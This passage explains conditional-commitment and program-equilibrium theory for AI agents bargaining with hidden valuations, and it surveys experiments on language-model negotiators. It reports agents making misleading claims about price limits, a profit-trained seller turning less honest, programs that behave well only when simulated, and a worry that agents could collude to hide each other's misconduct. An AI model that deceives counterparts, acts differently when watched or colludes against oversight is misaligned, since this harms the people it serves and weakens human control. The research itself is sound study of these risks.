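The theorem assumes that players can prove their type, whatever it is. This is reasonable when the type is an army's size or the terms of an existing contract, but many types consist of preferences. A buyer may value a house for its view, and no document can prove the highest price she would pay.

If only some players can prove their types, the truth-telling constraint still applies to the rest. Suppose a buyer who values the seller's good at 4 can prove it half the time, and a buyer who values it at 10 can never produce such proof. The seller can safely sell to a buyer with proof for 3. But a buyer without proof who claims to value the good at 4 might be lying, so the seller can sell it to her at 3 with a probability of at most 1/7, as before. The seller then earns about 5.36 on average, compared with 6 if every buyer could prove her valuation and 4.71 if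 none could.

Players must also be able to read and trust one another's devices. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their commitment strategies or their models' source code, and that their commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an "idealized standard" for bargaining without a trusted third party, and acknowledge that it requires a degree of transparency and commitment that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had.

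## Can computer programs make these commitments without leaking the type?

The devices in DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem disclose to, and cooperate with, only the exact devices on the agreed list. If players write them as programs, a trivial difference in wording can make the agreement fail. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out this weakness in Tennenholtz's program. Slightly different versions of it, written in different communities, defect on each other even though they follow the same rule.

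A program could search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, however that program's code is worded. But if the other program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output. It is easier to run the other program and see what it does.

### Cooperation by simulation

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that does this in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the action that program takes.

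If both players submit this program, the first copy simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on until one copy cooperates outright. The copy that simulated it then cooperates too, and so does each earlier copy. At ε = 0.01, the chain averages about 100 calls.

With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator), a program that always defects against Oesterheld's gets 5 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.04, compared with 3 for cooperating. Defecting occasionally also lowers the player's payoff. Each defection adds 2, but the opponent's program defects almost as often in response, and each of its defections subtracts 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium as long as ε is at most 1/3. Oesterheld's program also cooperates with any program that cooperates with it, however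 that program is written.

With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would usually simulate two more. Cooper and colleagues show that such programs may never finish. At ε = 0.01, each program would have about a 1% chance of ever choosing an action.

### Two kinds of call and a shared signal

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's idea to games with private types. Players may need to know one another's types to carry out the plan, so each program has to handle disclosure as well as action. A *disclosure call* to the program returns the players to whom it discloses its owner's type, and an *action call* returns an action.

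Each call may make both kinds of call to the other programs, so the number of simulations multiplies even with two players. If each call stopped independently of the others, the programs would usually run forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore make all calls at the same level stop together. The players' own programs run at level 1, the programs they simulate run at level 2, and so on. A shared signal provides a random number U_L between 0 and 1 for each level L. Every call at level L can read U_L and U_{L+1}.

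An action call at level L follows these rules:

- If U_{L+1} is at least ε, run the other programs' disclosure calls. If anyone withholds a type, punish. If everyone discloses, follow the plan outright when U_L is below ε. Otherwise, run the others' action calls as well, and follow the plan only if they all do.
- If U_{L+1} is below ε, run the others' disclosure calls, but cut off any that tries to run another program. Follow the plan if everyone discloses, and punish otherwise.

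A disclosure call at level L follows these rules:

- If U_L is below ε, disclose to everyone.
- Otherwise, run the others' disclosure and action calls. If they all disclose and follow the plan, disclose to everyone.
- If they don't, disclose to each player who discloses in return, provided that player is carrying out the punishment or U_{L+1} is below ε.

The last rule lets the punishers inform one another, as the theorem requires.

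The calls stop when two consecutive numbers are below ε. Suppose this first happens at levels 7 and 8. Disclosure calls at level 7 disclose at once. Action calls at level 7 run only shortened disclosure calls at level 8, which also disclose at once, so the action calls follow the plan. The calls at level 6 then find that everyone discloses and cooperates, so they do the same, and so on back to level 1. Any two consecutive numbers are both below ε with probability ε², so the programs are certain to stop eventually.

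A program can't follow a plan that depends on everyone's type without having those types, so it needs the shortened calls to get them even when it would otherwise cooperate outright. These calls cut off further simulations, which prevents another long chain. The drawback is that the program may punish a cooperative player. If a player's program always runs the other programs before disclosing its type, the shortened call treats it as a refusal, which happens with probability about ε.

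### Why the level has to stay hidden

The signal gives a program the random numbers for its level, but not the level itself. If a program could detect its level, it could follow the plan whenever another program simulated it and deviate at level 1, where its action counts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would earn 5 instead of 3, because the opponent's simulations would show only cooperation and the opponent's program would therefore cooperate.

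DiGiovanni and Clifton assume a signal that can read the chain of calls and match the numbers to the levels without revealing the level. Cooper and colleagues need only an ordinary list of shared random numbers. Each of their programs removes some numbers from the front of the list before passing it to the programs it simulates. A simulated program can't distinguish a shortened list from a full one, so it can't detect that it is being simulated. However, their programs are for games in which everyone knows the payoffs.

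Shared randomness also helps players coordinate a punishment. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14, but if both of the others hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. One lawyer isn't enough to stop a defector. Without shared randomness, one of the other two pirates may detect a defection that the other misses. A pirate who defects three quarters of the time can then average more than 10, whatever punishment the others use. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no programs that rely on simulation can sustain full cooperation in this game.

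### How much a player can gain by deviating

DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs form only an approximate equilibrium. The other players punish a deviation if U₁ and U₂ are both at least ε, which has probability (1 − ε)². In the remaining cases, the deviator may escape punishment and could earn at most ū, the highest payoff that any player can get in the base game. From this, they conclude that a player can gain at most

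ū × ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

by submitting a different program. (The formula assumes that payoffs are not negative.)

A smaller ε reduces this gain but makes the chain of simulations longer. If everyone submits DiGiovanni and Clifton's program, the chain is 1/ε² levels deep on average:

| ε | Bound on the gain, as a share of the highest payoff | Average number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 2.0% | 10,000 |
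| **0.05** | 10.8% | 400 |
| **0.10** | 23.5% | 100 |

With two players, the number of calls roughly doubles at each level, so running them all would be impossible even at ε = 0.10. Cooper and colleagues avoid this in their own programs by storing results, since most of the simulations are duplicates. The same should work here. All calls at one level use the same random numbers, so each program needs only one disclosure call and one action call per level.

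A player can exploit the cases in which the others cooperate without checking. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a program defects only when the number for its own level is below ε. The opponent's program cooperates without checking when U₁ is below ε, and it simulates the other program's action only at a level whose number is at least ε, so it never detects the defection. At ε = 0.01, the deviator earns 5 one time in a hundred and 3 otherwise, for an average of 3.02. The gain of 0.02 is well within the bound of about 0.10.

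The bound omits one small leak. A deviator who discloses her own type can learn the others' types if U₃ is below ε, even when they go on to punish her. She can then respond better to the punishment than the theorem allows. Counting these cases raises the bound at ε = 0.01 from about 2% to about 3%.

The problem is larger if a program can behave differently each time it runs. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then keep everything or return $4. The plan is for player 1 to send the money and player 2 to return $4, which leaves player 2 with $2. Suppose player 2's program randomly keeps everything a quarter of the time. Player 1's program simulates it once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, which happens three quarters of the time. Player 2 earns $3 on average when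 player 1 sends the money, so player 2 expects $2.25 overall. This gain of $0.25 over the plan is about twice what the bound allows at ε = 0.01.

DiGiovanni and Clifton rule this out by assuming, as Cooper and colleagues note, that programs can directly observe one another's randomisation probabilities. A single simulation would then show that player 2 sometimes keeps everything. It is less clear what prevents a program from varying its behaviour with the shared numbers, which every call can read. Such variation could be especially harmful when types are private, because a program that complied when simulated could learn the others' types and then deviate at level 1.

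Without direct observation, player 1 can solve the problem in this game by running player 2's program twice and sending the money only if it returns $4 both times. With shared randomness, Cooper and colleagues' programs can also respond to a whole history of simulated rounds, so player 1 would almost certainly find out if player 2 kept the money in a quarter of them.

### Code that contains the type

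A player needs access to a program's code to simulate it. But in DiGiovanni and Clifton's setting, the code has to contain its owner's type, because the program receives only the list of programs, the random signals and an instruction to disclose or act. If a buyer's program includes a line that sets her valuation to 10, for instance, the seller could read her valuation there even if the program doesn't reveal it when instructed to disclose.

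He could then refuse the plan and still exploit what he had read, as with public contracts.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest dividing the program into modules, so that players can publish the code for their strategy while keeping their private data hidden. A seller could then run the buyer's strategy for every possible valuation and check that it always followed the plan, without learning which valuation was real. He would still need assurance that the published strategy was the one that would run, and that the hidden data were genuine. An AI system might also lack separable modules. If its strategy and private information are spread across the same neural network, showing one may reveal the other.

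A strategy can reveal a type even when it contains no private data. Suppose a buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a seller with cost c maximises his expected profit by setting a price of (1 + c)/2. A buyer who sees a price of 0.65 can then infer that the seller's cost is 0.3. Conditional disclosure avoids this because every type submits the same device.

Cryptography offers another solution. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, show how someone can commit to a rule without revealing it. In the case of a seller, their protocol has three steps:

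1. The seller sends the buyer a coded message that fixes his pricing rule, with a proof that the rule has certain properties. For example, the message can prove that the buyer never gains by misreporting her valuation.
2. The buyer decides whether to take part. If she does, she reports her valuation.
3. The seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the rule he committed to.

The protocol uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. It needs no mediator, who might leak the secret. Canetti and colleagues recount that Goethe once gave his lawyer a secret minimum price for one of his works, and the lawyer told the publisher. The guarantees assume that neither side can solve certain hard mathematical problems, and they can fail with small probability. An honest participant needs about as much computing power as under an ordinary public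 rule.

The protocol hides only the seller's information, since the buyer still has to report her valuation to him. But she can wait until he has proved that his rule meets her conditions. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example of two countries, country 1 could use a similar proof to show that it had ruled out a sneak attack before country 2 admitted inspectors.

### Inspection inside a sealed environment

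DiGiovanni and Clifton also propose that AI agents place copies of themselves in a secure box. Inside, the copies can read one another's full code, including private information, but they cannot act outside it. They work out what each agent's device would do and report only the resulting actions and disclosures to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

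DiGiovanni and Clifton regard the box as a security mechanism rather than a mediator because it doesn't choose the outcome. But it would have to recognise indirect leaks. For instance, a copy that had seen a rival's type could recommend one action if the type was strong and another if it was weak, which would let its owner infer the type.

*NDAI Agreements* (2025), by Stephenson and colleagues, develops a related idea for the sale of inventions. A buyer can't judge an invention's value if the inventor reveals nothing, but an inventor who describes it can't take the knowledge back, and the buyer may use it without paying. In the paper's model, both sides delegate the negotiation to AI agents inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer that outsiders cannot read. The buyer's agent can inspect the invention there, but the buyer cannot. If the agents agree, the hardware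 releases the invention and the payment commitment together.

This is a form of conditional disclosure, because the buyer receives the invention only as part of a deal. The model also allows for agents that make mistakes. A budget cap limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay, and an acceptance threshold prevents the seller's agent from accepting too little. Stephenson and colleagues find that the arrangement still works well despite a broad range of errors.

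Hardware security limits what the inventor can safely disclose. According to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), a later study that uses language models as the seller's agent, the design fully protects inventions only up to a threshold value. Above it, the inventor can disclose only part of the invention, though this is still better than disclosing nothing. A threshold makes sense because a more valuable secret gives the buyer more reason to break into the hardware. The arrangement also replaces a trusted mediator with hardware whose maker both sides have to trust.

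A sealed environment can keep a type secret, but it cannot always verify that the type was reported truthfully. Agents inside it can judge an invention by inspecting it. If a buyer misstates her valuation to her own agent, however, inspection will reveal only the number she entered, so the truth-telling constraint would still apply. Inspection could remove this constraint if an AI agent were bargaining for itself and its own code determined its preferences.

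### Programs that see each other only in part

In practice, a player may be able to query another's AI system without seeing its code, or may know only which company trained it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models such cases. Each program receives a belief about the other program, which is a probability distribution over all the programs the other player could have submitted. A *transparency map* assigns to each program the belief that the other program receives about it. If the map identifies every program exactly, the model reduces to Tennenholtz's setting. If the map assigns the same belief to every program, commitments reveal nothing and players are effectively choosing actions in the base game.

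Suppose player 2's program receives as input only the name of the company that made player 1's program. Company A makes both a program that cooperates with cooperators and one that always defects. Player 2's program must treat them alike, so if it cooperates with the first, player 1 can switch to the second and earn 5 instead of 3. Cooperation can be sustained only if player 2's program can tell them apart.

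In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged as more successful programs gradually became more common. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI agents will cooperate with one another against human interests, for example when one agent is supposed to report another's misconduct, so they suggest limiting how much such agents can learn about each other.

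Their framework doesn't cover private types. It allows uncertainty about the programs' code, but assumes that everyone knows the payoffs. One could extend it by letting each type submit its own program. A transparency map that revealed a program's strategy but not its private data would then describe the separate modules that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose. More transparency might not increase cooperation in such a model, because a program that revealed its owner's type could make a refusal harder to punish.

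## What follows for AI agents that bargain over hidden valuations?

Suppose a factory owner sends an AI agent to buy a used machine and gives it a secret limit, the highest price it may pay. The machine's owner also sends an agent, whose secret limit is the lowest price it may accept. As in the earlier trading example, the buyer's limit is 20 or 100 and the seller's is 0 or 80, and all four combinations are equally likely. If the agents can make conditional commitments, how much they can gain depends on whether they can prove their limits and when they can read each other's limits.

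### Which theorem applies

If neither agent can prove its limit, Forges's theorem applies. An agent with a limit of 100 can always behave like one with a limit of 20, so the best sustainable plan must cancel some worthwhile trades. That plan yields 33⅓ on average, compared with 35 for efficient trade. This ceiling holds in every equilibrium, however capable the agents are, because it comes from the incentive to lie.

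An agent's code or prompt might reveal its limit. If this happens only after both agents have committed, Peters and Szentes's theorem applies. Because the limits are independent and neither owner's payoff depends on the other's limit, the agents can still sustain every outcome that Forges's theorem allows. This might not hold if the seller's prompt mentioned a hidden defect, since the buyer's payoff would then depend on what the seller knows. A leak is more dangerous if it comes before the agents have committed. A seller's agent that reads that the buyer's limit is 100 can commit to a price of 99, and the buyer's agent can then do no better than to accept a gain of 1.

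If the agents can prove their limits and show them only to agents with matching devices, DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem applies. Every worthwhile trade can then take place, and the owners gain the full 35. But an AI agent may be unable to prove how much its owner values the machine.

### Proving the instruction but not the valuation

Sealed hardware could prove which prompt an agent is running on, but the prompt shows only what the owner told the agent, and the owner may have lied. The argument that follows is an inference from the theorems, not a result from any of the papers.

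Suppose the buyer values the machine at 100 but writes a limit of 20 into her agent's prompt. The hardware confirms this limit, and the seller's agent accepts it as proof of her valuation. Her agent reports its instructions truthfully, but she has lied to it about her valuation. Under the efficient prices of 50, 20 and 80, the buyer gains 40 on average from the false limit and only 35 from the true one. A seller with a cost of 0 can gain just as much by setting a limit of 80.

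Any owner can write any prompt, so choosing a prompt is like choosing a device, and Forges's theorem applies to the owners. The truth-telling constraint now applies to the owners instead of the agents, and the most the owners can gain together is again 33⅓.

Attestation is still useful because it prevents an agent from changing its limit after learning something about the other side. But the risk of losing the trade deters a buyer from lying only if a failed negotiation is final. If she can send a second agent with a limit of 100 after one with a limit of 20 fails, she risks little by lying.

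Sometimes an owner can prove the valuation itself. A dealer who has agreed to resell the machine for 20 can show the contract. But the contract proves her valuation only if she has no better offer, and she could be hiding one.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that owners could raise their payoffs by choosing how patient to tell their agents to be. In their experiments on supply contracts, the prompts specified each agent's patience, meaning how much value a deal lost with each round of delay, and both agents knew both figures. An owner's real loss from delay can differ from the figure in the prompt. Announced patience accounted for 90% of the variation that the experimental design could explain in how the gains were divided. Attesting the figures would not have removed the advantage of choosing them well, because the agents already knew them.

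### Do language models find the available trades?

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself, over the same 600 listings. In 400 listings the buyer's maximum price exceeded the seller's minimum, and in the other 200 no price was acceptable to both. The agents could send each other any message, but only formal offers were binding.

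When a profitable price existed, the models reached a deal between 86% and 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role. It is hard to tell how many of the missed deals were due to the hidden limits, because a simple rule would also have done well. In the Craigslist listings, the low market price is half the high one. The seller's limit lies between 60% and 90% of the low price, and the buyer's between 40% and 210% of it. If the agents always offered to trade at 90% of the low price, neither side would have any reason to lie. They would complete only about 89% of the worthwhile trades, but those trades would contain over 98% of the gains.

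The models also made deals they should have refused. When no price was profitable for both sides, buyers almost never paid more than their limit, but some sellers sold at a loss. Against o3, GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. All the theorems assume that a player refuses any deal that leaves her worse off than no deal. The prompts prohibited such deals, but the instruction did not reliably prevent them.

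Liang and Xu found a similar weakness in less capable models. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew the demand for the product, and the two agents had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The least capable group of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the most capable.

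The agents in this experiment reached agreement 98.9% of the time and obtained 95.4% of the possible gains before any allowance for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while players following the game's equilibrium would have taken 1.25. Depending on the patience figures, this delay cost between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. (Liang and Xu regard this as a stress test, since a few extra messages between computers may cost very little in practice.)

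More capable agents did not always get better terms. Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to models from the other two companies. Liang and Xu contrast this with Project Deal, a marketplace where Claude agents traded Anthropic employees' personal belongings with no human involvement in the bargaining. There, the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. Even there, attestation could have proven only the agents' instructions, because what an employee would pay for a colleague's belongings is a matter of preference.

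### Misstated and leaked limits

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested whether agents are honest about their limits. Five models bargained over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap, for up to six rounds. Each round followed the rules of Chatterjee and Samuelson's pricing game. In some negotiations each agent knew only its own limit, and in others one of the two also knew the other's.

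The models reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time. This does not contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because the buyer's limit was always above the seller's. For rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a fixed price of $2.10 would always have been acceptable to both sides.

One of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also served as the judge, so it rated its own conduct as well as the others'. It scored the agents' honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness, with 2 for withholding information without misleading anyone. Agents that knew both limits averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. They rarely lied outright but often made misleading claims. In one negotiation with both limits private, a seller running Claude Opus 4.7 overstated its lowest price by about $1.

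Surprisingly, agents did better when the other side knew their limit. When both limits were private, buyers got between 40% and 53% of the gains. When the seller also knew the buyer's limit, buyers got between 58% and 70%, and their share rose with all five models. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed agents made ambitious opening offers and the informed ones gave way.

But relying on this weakness would be risky. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a seller that knew the buyer's limit. Depending on the training method, this raised the price by 35% or 47% of the available gains. With the more effective method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. The training also made the seller less honest, although the reward depended only on profit. When they trained one model to play both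 roles against itself, it closed fewer deals than before.

Misleading the other side may bring only a small advantage. *PieArena* (2026) analysed 3,270 negotiation runs and found that when an agent told one more lie per message than its counterpart, it got about 3.2 percentage points more of the gains. This is only an association, so the lies may not have caused the difference.

Better information can also make agents bargain harder. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) compared negotiations under full and coarse information. When two agents used the same model, they made final offers in 17 of 30 negotiations with full information and in 5 of 30 with coarse information. Demands increased in 13 of those 17 negotiations and in 2 of those 5.

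Developers can instruct an agent to keep its price limit secret. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), for example, the prompt forbids the buyer from revealing its limit or accepting a higher price. Such a rule is weaker than a commitment device because it works only if the model follows it.

### Agents that read each other's code

Other experiments let agents make their behaviour depend on one another's programs or plans, but the agents had no private types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether language models can understand a strategy from its code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names and comments were hidden, and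 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

An agent with 88% accuracy still misjudges about one program in eight. A commitment device that relied on such judgments would sometimes punish a cooperative opponent or cooperate with one that planned to defect. DiGiovanni and Clifton's exact-match devices avoid these mistakes, but they can fail when programs differ only slightly.

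Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can take each other's coins. The programs could read each other's code during play. The agents then saw the code and the results and rewrote their programs, for ten versions in all. Some agents had instructions simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where this helped.

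All three kinds of agent generally did best against the ones told not to deceive. The non-deceptive agents lost only a moderate amount of their payoff to the others, and the agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to calculate which kinds would spread if successful ones became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either non-deceptive or deceptive agents could be stable. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

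The programs inspected the opponent's code most in their first versions. Later versions relied more on the opponent's past play, so they behaved more like players in a repeated game than like conditional commitment devices.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also used a language model to write programs in response to another agent's code. The model revised each program using feedback on its payoff and whether it ran correctly. They report that this method solved several standard coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together on a grid. These are easier tests of commitment than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because agents that want to coordinate have less reason to break an agreement.

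Agents can also learn by trial and error what to propose and when to commit. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, each agent announces the action it plans to take, sees the others' plans, and decides whether to commit. If every agent commits, they must all carry out their plans. Otherwise, each acts freely. As they learn, the agents take into account how their proposals affect the others' decisions. In several social dilemmas, these agents earned more than agents trained without commitments, with contracts that transferred rewards, or with a mediator.

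Unlike the devices in Forges's theorem, this protocol has no punishment for refusing a plan. If an agent refuses, everyone returns to the base game, so it has no reason to accept a plan that gives it less than it would earn there.

The experiments differ from the theorems in the following ways:

| Experiment | Were types private? | Could commitments depend on one another? |
|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | Yes, both limits | No, only accepted offers were binding |
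| Liang and Xu | Yes, the buyer's demand | No, only accepted contracts were binding |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Yes, one or both limits in most negotiations | No, only matching offers were binding |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | No | Yes, each program could read the other |
| Lin and colleagues | No | Partly, agents wrote programs in response to each other's code |
| *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* | No | Yes, plans were binding if every agent committed |

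None of these experiments combines private types with conditional commitments, so none tests the theorems directly.

### When agents commit to different plans

Even agents with suitable commitment devices have to agree on the same plan, and owners with different valuations prefer different plans. If the two devices specify different plans, the seller's agent keeps the machine and the buyer's agent pays nothing, even though both owners may have wanted to trade.

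*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies this danger when everyone's payoffs are known. In its main example, two people's AI assistants must each choose one of three time slots for a meeting. Slot 1 gives a payoff of 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives each person 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

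Each person might think that the other's program will probably demand the slot its owner prefers but give way to a program that never yields. Each would then submit a program that never yields, and both would get 0. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because either person would gain by switching programs. But DiGiovanni and colleagues allow mistaken beliefs, and require only that each player's program be the best one given that player's beliefs.

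They propose programs that can renegotiate. Each contains a default program and follows three steps:

1. Work out what would happen if both players used their default programs.
2. If the other program can also renegotiate, and both would replace that result with the same outcome, play that outcome. A program may propose only replacements that make neither player worse off.
3. Otherwise, follow the default program.

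For example, if both programs replace a failed meeting with slot 3, each person gets 1 instead of 0. This is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the players' programs that sometimes makes someone better off and never makes anyone worse off, whatever their default programs were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea for games that people delegate to others.

The players could still disagree about which improvement to make. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program accept a set of outcomes, and this set can depend on what the other program accepts. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other.

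When the default programs choose different slots, the first person can safely accept any outcome that gives her at least 1 and the other person exactly 1. These outcomes include slot 3 and her favourite, slot 1. The second person can do the same with the roles reversed. Slot 3 is in both sets, so they can always fall back on it. Accepting the additional outcomes doesn't encourage the other person to hold out for more, because those outcomes give that person no more than their worst efficient payoff.

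DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, in general, each player can expect to do at least as well by accepting such outcomes as by rejecting them. If both accept them, player i is guaranteed at least

min over efficient outcomes a of uᵢ(a),

the lowest payoff that she gets in any efficient outcome. Here that is 1 for each person. The result rests on several assumptions:

- Everyone knows the payoffs, and the programs can read one another exactly and always finish running.
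- The players can choose from a continuous range of outcomes, for instance by using lotteries.
- Each player is certain that the others will not punish her for being willing to renegotiate.
- Each player is also certain that the others will not respond to her additional outcomes by withdrawing ones that she would prefer.
- When accepting more outcomes makes no difference to a player's expected payoff, she accepts them.

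The assumptions about punishment are the most doubtful. They concern what players believe, and an owner who thinks the other side will exploit any sign of flexibility may still refuse to renegotiate.

The guarantee can also be very weak when two agents bargain over a price. Suppose everyone knows that the machine is worth 100 to the buyer and 0 to the seller. Trade is efficient at any price from 0 to 100, so each agent's lowest payoff from an efficient outcome is 0, the same as without a deal. The guarantee is worth more when every efficient outcome leaves both sides something, as in the meeting example, or when conflict would leave them worse off than no deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that players sometimes cannot do better than this minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

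Renegotiation can weaken the incentive to be honest when valuations are private. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that conditional disclosure could extend their approach to such games, but they leave this for later work. If the owners can prove their true valuations, renegotiation could restore a worthwhile trade without rewarding a lie.

If they can't, a program that always restored failed trades at the original price would undo the very cancellations that keep eager owners honest.
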